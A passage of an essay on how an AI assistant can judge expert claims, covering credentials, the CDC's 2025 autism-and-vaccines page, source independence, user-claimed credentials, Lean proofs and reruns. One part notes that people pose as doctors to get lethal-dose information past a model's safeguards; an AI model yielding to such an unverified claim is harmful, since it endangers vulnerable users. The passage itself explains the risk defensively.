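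The model made progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted, but OpenAI has withdrawn only about 0.4% of the papers it released. A reader who comes across one of the papers needs the withdrawal rate, preferably for papers of that kind. The proof that five colours can't cover the plane, for instance, has a Lean version of about 24,500 lines, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). We usually don't know how many problems human amateurs attempted or how many failed proofs they kept to themselves.

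AI could greatly lower or raise the share of challengers who are right. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 challengers are right, or 1%. If AI lets five times as many people publish a challenge but only doubles the number who are right, the share falls to 0.4%. If it instead leads most people to find their own mistakes and stay quiet, there might be 200 challengers of whom 50 are right, and the share rises to 25%. Both could be happening at once, the first among people who ask a chatbot to write up their theory and the second among people who have it run their code.

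### Where nobody has counted

Several of the rates an assistant most needs have no good denominator. Nobody knows how many people have emailed a journal about an error, how many blog posts claim to have found a bug in a published analysis, or what share of either turned out to be right. Nobody has a complete list of health agencies' statements that records whether each proved correct. The replication projects cover positive findings in quantitative research and leave out history, law and most of engineering.

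An assistant can still estimate how likely a claim is to be right by looking at claims of the same kind. A starting probability well below 1% fits the evidence for an amateur's general proof of a famous conjecture, while one near 40% fits a doubt about a medical practice that researchers consider worth a large trial. The blogger's claim falls somewhere in between. If the assistant starts at 1%, even a successful rerun would leave the blogger only 31% likely to be right, so the choice of starting probability matters.

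A developer could narrow that range without waiting for journals by collecting several hundred posts that each name a specific error in a specific paper, and paying people to rerun the analyses. The sample would include every such post from a fixed period, so that famous ones aren't overrepresented. That period would have to fall within recent months, because a rate from 2020 would describe bloggers who had no AI to help them.

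## Checking that a credential stands for expertise on this question

An error rate for "national health agencies" or "cardiologists" helps an assistant only if its source belongs to that group. A person's doctorate may be in another subject, and an official may publish a statement under an agency's name without asking the agency's scientists. So before giving a credential any weight, the assistant has to find out whether someone with expertise on the question made or approved the statement.

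The assistant can start with the quickest checks, which are whether the credential is real, current and in the right field, and then whether the institution produced the statement in its usual way. It takes longer to check the source's record, its interests, and whether other qualified people agree for their own reasons. If the source fails a check, the claim may still be true, but the assistant should give the credential no weight and treat the claim as if it came from a stranger.

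### Goldman's and Anderson's criteria

These checks come mostly from two philosophers, Goldman and Levy. Goldman recommends five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He is cautious about all five, and Levy thinks they are too weak for anyone who starts out trusting the wrong people.

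A novice can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because that requires knowing whether the premises are true and how well they support the conclusion. But the novice may learn something from how two experts respond to each other. In Goldman's example, one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence and never gets one in return. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are good, but can reasonably infer that the first expert probably knows more. Goldman puts much less trust in quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too.

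An assistant usually reads such exchanges in writing, where speed and polish matter less. But AI has made it easy to reply to every objection, so a full set of replies is no longer much of an achievement. Repeating a claim without answering a serious published objection still counts against a source.

Elizabeth Anderson (2011) is more hopeful than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can work out whom to trust about climate change. Her criteria are expertise, honesty, epistemic responsibility and consensus. To judge honesty, a layperson looks for conflicts of interest, past dishonesty and misrepresentation of opponents. Epistemic responsibility means being answerable to others who know the subject. Someone fails this test by avoiding peer review, or by repeating a publicly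 refuted claim without responding to the refutation.

Applying Anderson's criteria takes some knowledge of the subject, though not much. A layperson has to judge whether a supposed refutation really was one. Also, people who distrust a whole field will distrust its peer review.

### Is the credential real, relevant and current?

Checking that a credential exists is often easy. Many countries publish registers of licensed doctors, and universities list their staff. The check is worth making because fakes are easy to make. Swindlers have built websites that copy the names of real journals, and AI systems have repeated claims about an invented disease from papers whose supposed author was listed at a university that doesn't exist.

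Credentials also go out of date. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at a London teaching hospital, published a paper in *The Lancet* suggesting a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In 2010 the journal retracted the paper and Britain's General Medical Council struck him off the medical register. An assistant that found a news article from 2003 would still see him described as a doctor with a paper in a leading journal.

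A whole field can also have credentials without expertise. Grundmann points out that Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his own time but wouldn't be one today, whereas the phrenologist Franz Gall was never an expert, because nobody can judge personality from the shape of a skull. Even a genuine certificate in phrenology would give an assistant no evidence that its holder could do so. Goldman cites a more recent example, the psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1994 argument that much of the mental health profession had plenty of credentials but little demonstrated skill.

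The field also has to match the question. Anderson ranks people by how close their training is to it. In ascending order, her ranks are laypeople, scientists in other fields, scientists trained in the field, scientists now doing research in it, and its recognised leaders. She also allows for outsiders with a relevant skill, such as a statistician who judges how a field uses statistics. In the dispute about the memory course, the psychologists' training is directly relevant to whether a word-list test measures memory. But the blogger's claim is about a line of code, and a programmer with no background in psychology may be better qualified than the psychologists to assess it. The assistant should match the credential to the disputed step rather than to the paper's title.

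In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Nathan Ballantyne (2019) examines experts who judge questions outside their field. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later promoted large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer. Trials at the Mayo Clinic found that the vitamin did not help cancer patients. According to Ballantyne, such an expert may lack the other field's evidence, its skills or both. Reading can make up for missing evidence, but an expert who lacks the skills may misread it without noticing.

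Ballantyne also points out that many questions belong to more than one field. Whether a school should buy the memory course depends on psychology, statistics, economics and knowledge of how teachers spend their time. Nobody is fully qualified to answer it, so every expert who tries is trespassing to some extent. He thinks experts in this position should usually be more modest or work with people from the other fields.

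An assistant that dismissed everyone who argued outside their own field would have dismissed Aubrey de Grey, the biologist who raised the known lower bound on the number of colours needed for the plane. Pauling's prizes gave listeners little reason to believe him about vitamin C, but the reason to disbelieve him came from the trials, not the prizes.

### Does the institution's usual process stand behind the statement?

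People trust an agency's statements mainly because its specialists review the evidence first. If officials skip that review, the statement may look the same to readers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, provided a clear example in November 2025.

For years the CDC told the public that vaccines do not cause autism. In the December 2024 version of its web page *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), it wrote that "no links have been found between any vaccine ingredients and ASD" (autism spectrum disorder). On 19 November 2025 it replaced the text. In the new version of *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency says its earlier claim was not "evidence-based", because researchers have yet to show that infant vaccines play no part. It also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

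The CDC presented no new study of its own. On the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, it relied on reviews from 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to decide either way. On the MMR vaccine, it acknowledged that reviewers had found strong evidence of no association, but objected that all the studies were observational. The CDC also discussed a July 2025 study of more than 1.2 million Danish children that found no link between aluminium in vaccines and autism. It instead highlighted two supplementary figures, one of which showed a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per extra milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018.

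There is good evidence that the agency's scientists had little to do with the change. In *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, FactCheck.org cites reporting by The Washington Post and STAT in which former CDC leaders and current officials said that career staff neither knew about the change nor took part in it. *Vaccines Don't Cause Autism* reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who oversees the CDC, said he had personally instructed it to abandon its position. Kennedy is a lawyer and a longtime campaigner against vaccines. His post gives him power over what the agency publishes, but it isn't evidence that he knows what causes autism.

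The CDC's page still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", now with an asterisk. In the footnote, the CDC explains that it kept the heading because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee. Cassidy, a doctor who supports vaccines, had backed Kennedy's nomination only after Kennedy promised not to take down such statements. An assistant would report opposite conclusions depending on whether it retrieved only the heading or only the first paragraph, and neither reflects a fresh review by the CDC's scientists.

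The health department's communications director defended the change to FactCheck.org as a common-sense update in line with the department's commitment to transparency and "gold standard science". The CDC also accused its own predecessors, writing that health agencies had spread the earlier statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy. If that is true, the process behind the old page deserves some suspicion too. An assistant has to apply the check even to statements it agrees with, and it should be able to support the old conclusion from the studies without relying on the CDC's name.

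Setting aside the CDC's credential, some of the new page's arguments are correct. Reviewers found the evidence on the whooping cough vaccine inadequate, and FactCheck.org accepts that researchers have not tested every vaccine individually for a link to autism. But no amount of research can completely rule out an effect. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the CDC's reasoning to telling pregnant women to stop driving because nobody has proved that driving doesn't cause autism.

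The CDC's treatment of the Danish study fails Anderson's test of responsibility in a way a layperson could notice. Kennedy had used the study's supplementary data to question its conclusions. On 11 August the journal's editor-in-chief replied that the researchers had made more than 540 secondary comparisons, some of which would probably look significant by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, about 27 would do so even if aluminium had no effect. Three months later the CDC made the same kind of argument from the supplementary data without answering the editor.

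Within months of taking office in 2025, Kennedy also dismissed every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory board and appointed replacements, including prominent vaccine sceptics. The American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued over the changes to the board and to the vaccine schedule, arguing that the government had broken the law on how agencies make decisions. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reports that a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against the department in March 2026. The injunction isn't a final ruling, and the suit was about procedure rather than whether vaccines are safe. But an assistant needs to know about the procedure here, and court records can include details of it that an agency's website omits.

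Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that by August 2026 some paediatricians and health departments were writing their own vaccine guidance. John Snyder, a Massachusetts paediatrician who had turned to the CDC for the latest research for 30 years, told Brown that it had become "a completely unreputable source of information".

### What is the source's record?

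Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, but a novice can't read the record if judging an expert's past answers takes expertise. His solution is that some answers become easy to check later. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone whose predictions keep coming true in this way must know something, and so must a mechanic whose repairs work.

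Such successes are most impressive when guessing would almost never produce them. Someone who guesses at five yes-or-no questions will get them all right about 3% of the time. A doctor who picks one medicine out of tens of thousands and cures the patient faster than the illness would have passed probably wasn't guessing. After verifying a few experts this way, a novice can extend some trust to the people those experts train and the colleagues they recommend.

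Laypeople can't check many experts' records in this way. A parent can't look back at an epidemiologist's papers and see which were right, and a juror can't research the expert witnesses. An assistant can search for replications, corrections and retractions in minutes, but it often has to rely on the field's own experts to judge which findings held up. If the whole field is mistaken, those experts will have excellent records by its standards, as successful phrenologists presumably did.

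How much an agency's record counts also depends on whether the people and procedures that earned it are still in place. The CDC's past accuracy about vaccines is good evidence for a new statement only if its scientists still review such statements. The day after the change, autism researchers disagreed about how much of the agency's information could still be trusted. In The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025), Maureen Durkin of the University of Wisconsin-Madison considered most of the agency's other information on autism accurate and helpful. Mandell thought nobody could trust what it told the public, even though highly qualified scientists still worked there.

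Durkin's approach is more useful to an assistant because it treats each subject separately. If a CDC page on insulin storage hasn't changed since 2023, it is probably as reliable as it ever was. The assistant should be most careful with vaccine pages, especially recently changed ones, and can compare them with archived copies.

Eric Fombonne, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Oregon Health & Science University, told The Transmitter that for him to trust a new CDC finding, the researchers would have to register their analyses in advance and release all the data, along with the plan and the code. Anyone could then check the finding, as they can check the psychologists' study, and the agency's name would matter much less.

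The health department has begun to build a new record, promising on the changed page a comprehensive assessment of the causes of autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that nine months later, Kennedy's research had not yet produced evidence of a link with vaccines, although President Trump had publicly blamed childhood vaccines for the rise in autism and ordered changes to the childhood vaccine schedule.

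### Who gains?

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which authors funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time and those funded by drug companies 5% of the time. So, as with the psychologists' defence of their own result, a company-funded analysis that favours the drug is weak evidence, while one that goes against it would be much stronger. The gap doesn't prove that the company-funded authors were biased, though, because companies may mostly pay for analyses of drugs they already expect to look good.

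A novice can use two experts' interests to choose between them only if those interests differ. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because the experts a novice might consult for a second opinion have them too. For example, researchers competing for money may all overstate how strong their evidence is, and outsiders will struggle to notice.

Each side of the vaccine dispute accuses the other of conflicts of interest. Fombonne alleged that Kennedy and others had an undisclosed conflict because of litigation over aluminium in vaccines. Critics of vaccines point to the money manufacturers make and their links with doctors. Anders Hviid, an author of the 2025 Danish study and a critic of the CDC, also has a reputation to protect. An assistant should note these interests and give each person's opinion somewhat less weight, but should not expect them to settle the dispute.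 It should care more about whether researchers with different employers, funders and rivals found the same thing.

### Do other qualified people agree independently?

Suppose three sources say that a claim is true, and each statement has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the sources reached their views independently, the ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and a claim that started at a 20% probability rises to 94%. If the second and third sources copied the first, the ratio stays at 4 and the probability rises only to 50%.

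Goldman proves the general point with Bayes' rule. Let X and Y stand for two people's believing a claim, H. The likelihood ratio for both believing it is:

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)

The first fraction is the evidence from the first person alone, and the second is what the second person adds. If the first is a guru and the second a devoted follower, the follower will agree with the guru whether H is true or false, so the second fraction is 1. Even someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time adds nothing if they are as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

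The second person's agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree if the first person is right than if the first is wrong. They might have run a separate experiment, or listened to the first person's reasons, looked hard for objections and found that none held up. So experts who learn from one another can still provide several pieces of evidence, though fewer than a simple count would suggest. The table shows how quickly copying reduces the total in the three-source example.

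| How the second and third sources reached their view | Combined ratio | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Each checked the claim itself | 64 | 94% |
| Each copied the first half the time | 9 | 69% |
| Both always copied the first | 4 | 50% |

For the middle row, suppose a source that checks for itself endorses the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. Once the first source has endorsed the claim, a second source that copies half the time will agree 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% if it is false, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

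In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but holds that people whose beliefs aren't independent can sometimes add evidence. He thinks Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower could add evidence by choosing well whom to follow. Suppose two doctors disagree, and each patient has a 60% chance of picking the better one. A patient who chooses the first doctor will repeat whatever that doctor says, but the choice itself is evidence for the first doctor, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If ten patients independently chose the first doctor, their combined ratio would be about 58.

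Goldman could accept this example. Patients who choose their doctor well are more likely to end up agreeing with one who is right, so they aren't non-discriminating reflectors. His formula still holds, but an assistant can't assume that all followers are like the guru's, so it has to check how they came to follow.

The patients may have chosen by watching one another. Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people sensibly set aside their own judgment because of what others have chosen. If the first two patients pick the first doctor, a third who slightly prefers the second may decide that two people's impressions outweigh their own. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a hundred patients may add no more evidence than the first two did, a ratio of 2.25.

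An assistant can often find out who copied whom by following citations back and comparing dates. Shared mistakes are especially strong evidence of copying. If five websites give the same wrong year for a trial, they almost certainly have a common source. Agreement among several AI models is also weaker evidence than it seems, since their developers trained them on much of the same text.

Many organisations rejected the CDC's new position on vaccines and autism, but their statements overlap. The National Foundation for Infectious Diseases (NFID, 2025) called the position "a blatant falsehood". Autism and disability groups said something similar a few days later in AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025). Both statements relied on the same body of research, so they show that people who know the research read it the same way, but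 they aren't two separate findings that vaccines are safe.

The independent evidence comes from the studies, and the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics counted more than 40 high-quality ones since 1998, by independent researchers in seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people. Even these overlap, because Hviid was an author of Danish studies in 2002, 2019 and 2025. An assistant could allow for this by counting all the work in each country as a single study and giving each a ratio of only 3 in favour of no link large enough to detect. If errors in the seven countries' studies were unrelated, the combined ratio would still be 3⁷, or 2,187. A single flaw that affected all seven would reduce it, but anyone defending the CDC's new position would have to identify that flaw.

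### A chatbot limited to official sources

The US government takes the opposite approach to this checking with its chatbot, America.gov, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". The chatbot launched on 29 September 2026 and draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*. Using only official sources is sensible for a question about a passport fee, because the government sets the fee.

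The rule works less well for medicine, because the government doesn't decide what causes autism. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics and found that it got some things right and others wrong. Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, notes that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. An assistant that can consult only official sources can't compare the CDC's page with what the American Academy of Pediatrics or the Danish researchers say. A chatbot limited to the publications of Kennedy's department can't give patients a second opinion on what the department says, though Kennedy said on the day of the launch that AI could give them a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

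But official sources don't always agree with the officials in charge. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) found that the chatbot used government records to contradict several of President Trump's claims. Trump had said the country was requiring "72 jabs" for children. The chatbot answered that the country had no such requirement, and that the CDC gives guidance to clinicians. Asked about Trump's claim that grocery prices had come way down, it cited Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that showed no such fall. The bureau's statisticians had collected those prices by their usual methods, so the answer rested on the kind of process that the CDC's new page lacked.

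The chatbot did not give such answers consistently. By the afternoon of the launch it refused to answer the question about groceries, and by evening it was answering similar questions again. On the first day it said that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the next morning the chatbot told Lotz it did not provide political commentary, "including election results", while some of her colleagues still got an answer. By the time her article appeared, it was telling her again that Biden had won. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the chatbot continued that same day to contradict Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

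Legum concluded that the government had censored the chatbot, but the pattern has other possible explanations. A former government technology official told Lotz that a model can classify a borderline political question either way by chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle such questions differently, and the site may reuse stored answers for up to two hours. The public can't see the instructions the government gave the models, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

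Another assistant that comes across an answer from America.gov's chatbot should therefore look for the record behind it. If it finds the inflation figures on the bureau's own site, the chatbot's summary adds no further evidence because it only repeats them. Otherwise, the assistant has only a statement from a system whose answers changed within a day.

### When the user claims the credential

An assistant usually can't check a user's claim to be a cardiologist. In many conversations that doesn't matter. If the user wants a technical explanation of how a heart drug works, the assistant can give one, and little harm follows if the claim is false. The claim matters more when the user relies on it to dispute something, such as a published guideline.

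Suppose 70% of users who call themselves cardiologists are telling the truth, and that on a yes-or-no question about the heart, a real cardiologist is right 90% of the time and anyone else 50%. A confirmed cardiologist's opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 9, while the opinion of a user with an unconfirmed claim has a ratio of about 3.5. If only 30% were telling the truth, the second ratio would be about 1.6. So the assistant should give the user's opinion some weight, but less than a confirmed cardiologist's. And if a panel of cardiologists wrote a guideline after reviewing the trials, even a real cardiologist's disagreement may not outweigh it.

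People are more likely to lie about having a credential when they have more to gain by it. Someone has little reason to falsely claim to be a doctor to get a more technical explanation, but much more reason to do so to learn how much of a sedative would be fatal, so the claim deserves less belief in the second case. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that the model might give more latitude on maximum doses to someone it has good evidence is a doctor, while bearing in mind that people sometimes pose as professionals to get around its safeguards.

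What the user writes also provides some evidence. A self-described cardiologist who confuses two common heart drugs probably isn't one. Correct jargon is weaker evidence, because anyone can have another chatbot write the message. Asking for the reason behind the user's view is usually more productive. If the user names a trial missing from the guideline, the assistant can look it up, and it no longer matters much who the user is. Other reasons, such as the user's experience with hundreds of patients, are harder to check, so the assistant still has to rely on the unconfirmed claim.

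A company that builds a product on the assistant can sometimes do the checking instead. A hospital could verify its staff when they log in and tell the assistant which of them are cardiologists. If it tells the assistant only that the user works there, the assistant still can't distinguish a cardiologist from someone in the billing office.

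## Judging how good an argument is

When a user names a trial that a guideline left out, or a blogger quotes a faulty line of code, the assistant can examine that evidence as well as the speaker's credentials. How much an argument that passes the assistant's check should change its mind depends mostly on how often that check passes arguments for false conclusions. The table ranks five checks by this false-acceptance rate. The rates for a rerun and a plain reading are the ones assumed earlier for the blogger's post, and the other three are equally rough guesses. Every check is assumed to pass 90% of arguments for true conclusions.

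| Check | False-acceptance rate | If the claim was 20% likely | If the claim was 1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | 0.1% | 99.6% | 90% |
| Rerun of the code or data | 2% | 92% | 31% |
| Tracing the citations | 10% | 69% | 8% |
| Search for omitted evidence | 20% | 53% | 4% |
| Plain reading | 30% | 43% | 3% |

The order is more reliable than the numbers. Few claims allow all five checks. Nobody can write a historian's reading of a damaged manuscript as a formal proof, for example. The checks also catch different faults. A rerun won't reveal a trial that the author never mentioned, so when an argument passes one check, an assistant still has a reason to try the others.

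### Machine-checked proofs

An AI assistant checks a proof written in Lean, the language that Axiom used for the classification of finite simple groups, by compiling the files itself and having Lean list every assumption the proof depends on. It needs the list because a Lean file can compile even when some steps are marked as unproved. If the list contains only the standard axioms, the assistant can skip the proof, which may run to tens of thousands of lines, and read just the theorem and its definitions.

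Nearly all the remaining risk is in those definitions. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If an author's file defined a prime as any odd number, Lean would accept a proof of the conjecture, because every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers. Real mistakes are subtler. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh compared the English and Lean versions of 488 competition problems in a popular set and found discrepancies in more than half.

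A formal proof covers only the mathematics. If someone proves that cases peak in March in a model of an epidemic, the assistant still has to ask whether the model fits the disease.

### Two assumptions that experts relied on

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n². The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and its textbook methods take time proportional to n³. For years computer scientists relied on the hypotheses that nobody could lower either exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, proved both false with algorithms that take time proportional to n^1.9992 and n^2.9995.

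For a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent cuts the running time by less than 2%, and the algorithm has hidden overheads that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. A programmer should therefore keep using the old method. But the hypotheses ruled out even a tiny reduction in the exponent, so they were wrong.

The experts had good reasons to believe the hypotheses. Decades of work had produced only savings too small to change the exponent, and researchers had proved that some restricted kinds of algorithm could never do better. They had also found many reductions, which turn a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another. People had failed to speed up any of these linked problems, and for many of them, a faster algorithm would have refuted one of the hypotheses.

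Researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard. The number of these problems was not evidence for the hypotheses, though it looked like it. When the new algorithm appeared, the same reductions gave faster algorithms for dozens of them at once. For others, such as finding three points on a line, the reductions go in the wrong direction to transfer the speedup. Those problems are no easier than before, but the main evidence that they are hard is gone.

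Years of failed attempts are also stronger evidence when the attempts were thorough. The new algorithm modifies Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm, which relies on an algebraic identity that Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Both problems also had fast solutions in some more powerful theoretical models of computing, which were hints that faster algorithms might exist. Nobody knows of comparable solutions for CNF-SAT, the problem behind a third well-known hypothesis, which the new result does not disprove.

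An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. It worked without human input and produced 16 million tokens (the word fragments that language models write in). Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two professors under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation. They simplified and extended it, and after they finished the paper, Anthropic had a model check the main results in Lean. Anyone can compile the Lean files, so a sceptic can believe the theorem without first settling doubts about the company's motives or the professors' independence.

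The Lean files cover 3SUM and shortest paths for whole numbers, along with everything those proofs rely on. The paper's list of formalized results doesn't include the versions for real numbers or the refutation of three related conjectures, so an assistant should be slightly less sure of those. For the formalized results, it should read how the files define running time, since the hypotheses were about running time. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), written by other people and released the same month, provides some further support because it is hard to simplify a proof without understanding it. However, it builds on the original, so it isn't an independent discovery.

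Suppose an anonymous author had posted the same claim in 2025, and that one in 1,000 such claims is right. Even if the post had seemed convincing on a plain reading, the claim would have had only a 0.3% chance of being true. A Lean proof would have raised that to 47%. The assistant should then have read the formal statement closely, because a mistake there would be the most likely way for a false claim to have passed Lean's check. If the statement was correct, the assistant should have believed the anonymous author over nearly every expert in the field.

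### Rerunning code and data

To rerun an analysis, the assistant can run the original code unchanged to see whether it produces the published numbers, or run it with a suspected error corrected. It can also write its own analysis from the raw data without looking at the original code, so that it doesn't copy a bug. For the memory course, it should also check the group labels against the document that explains the data file, because correct code can still give wrong results if the labels are wrong.

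Rerunning a study's analysis can't detect false data, because code run on invented patients will reproduce the invented result. Jack Lawrence would not have found the copied text and inconsistent records that exposed the ivermectin study if he had only rerun its statistics.

Critics can also describe a choice as an error when they would simply have chosen differently. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had made different but mostly defensible decisions, such as whether to allow for a player's position. If a critic changes one such decision and the effect disappears, the assistant has learned that the result depends on that decision,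 but not that the original researchers made a mistake, as they would have if they had swapped two labels in the data. When the dispute is about choices, the assistant can run the analysis with every reasonable combination and tell the user how many keep the original result.

### Tracing the citations

To trace a citation, the assistant opens the source and checks that it exists, supports the sentence citing it, and hasn't been retracted. If the source only cites another source, the assistant follows the citations until it reaches the original data. It can skip citations that the conclusion doesn't depend on.

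Human authors often get citations wrong. Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, estimated that about 17% of the statements that medical articles attribute to a source are inaccurate, and that about 8% are seriously inaccurate. If an argument depends on ten such statements and the errors are unrelated, there is a 57% chance that at least one is seriously inaccurate. So one bad citation doesn't show that an author is unusually careless, though it may remove a step that the argument needs.

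An argument can be misleading even if every citation in it is accurate. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg traced the claims in 242 papers about a protein's role in a muscle disease. Four papers whose data supported the popular view received 94% of the citations to original data. Six papers whose data weakened or contradicted it received the other 6%. Someone who checked the citations in a typical one of these papers would have found real supporting data but would never have come across the contrary results.

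### Looking for what the author left out

A one-sided argument is hard to judge without looking for evidence it may have left out. Anyone who believes it, even after following the reasoning carefully, is trusting its author to have included the relevant facts. The assistant therefore searches for the opposite conclusion, published replies, failed replications, and trials that researchers registered but never reported.

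The search fails when the missing evidence isn't public. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the US drug regulator's files on 74 antidepressant trials. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and the companies had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they had published 3 as negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and hadn't published 22. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the regulator considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

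Even a thorough search of the journals would have missed those 22 trials. An assistant might have noticed the gap by comparing the journals with a trial register, which lists studies before their results are known. In fields without registers, finding no counter-evidence should reassure an assistant only to the extent that it would have expected to find some if it existed.

### Why a convincing argument can be weak evidence

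Often the assistant can only read the argument and decide whether it seems right. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) describes how unreliable this can be. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which proposed a radical revision of ancient history, and it seemed obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been convinced. The replies convinced him again, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

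He escaped by reading other fringe historians. Many were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, and they contradicted one another. One thought Noah's Flood was a memory of the fall of Atlantis, while another blamed the Flood on a change in the Earth's orbit. Most of the theories had to be false, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors. If someone offers him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

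The essay's title refers to this refusal, which Alexander defends with Bayes' rule. If false arguments in a field convince him as often as true ones do, the likelihood ratio of being convinced is 1, so he should believe what he believed before. That is correct, but he goes too far when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the argument is right, since his starting probability was presumably not zero.

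A developer could test an assistant for gullibility in the same way he discovered his own. One model would write the strongest case it can for each of ten incompatible answers to a question, and another model would read each case on its own and say whether it accepts the answer. At most one answer can be true, so if the second model accepts seven, it has accepted at least six false ones. The developer can tell this without knowing which answer is true, and should then give little weight to how convincing that model finds an argument in that field.

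Scott Alexander usually trusts his own reasoning, except when he meets carefully constructed and notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also thinks society needs people who take strange arguments seriously, because only they can discover that something basic is wrong. He had difficulty with *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book that argued strongly that the medical establishment was wrong about diet, because he had no good way to tell whether to dismiss it as he had dismissed Velikovsky.

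Some of Alexander's readers thought he gave up too early. One had no training in biology but could tell a study of 15 people from one of 15,000, and had caught arithmetic errors in popular fitness books. Another answered that they knew equally confident scientists with doctorates who thought global warming was a hoax. A third recommended testing arguments against reality. Alexander replied that this was the hard part, because people can usually choose which of several conflicting studies to believe. He agreed, though, that questions with an easy test are the least vulnerable to cranks. Most of the disagreement disappears if we ask what the reader can check, because a reader can check the arithmetic in a fitness book much better than a theory about the Bronze Age.

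### How well AI systems judge reasoning

In 2025 AI models were poor at finding serious errors in published papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Guijin Son and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known one. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded. But because o3 missed 79% of the known errors, readers had little reason to trust a paper just because the model found no errors in it.

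Later that year, in *To Err Is Human*, Federico Bianchi and colleagues used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or calculations, in published AI papers. Human experts examined 316 of its reports and confirmed 263, or 83%. The two percentages measure different things, because most of the mistakes in the second study were too small to lead to a retraction. Together, the studies suggest that an assistant should take a recent model's report of a specific error seriously and check it against the paper, but shouldn't treat a clean report as proof that a paper is sound.

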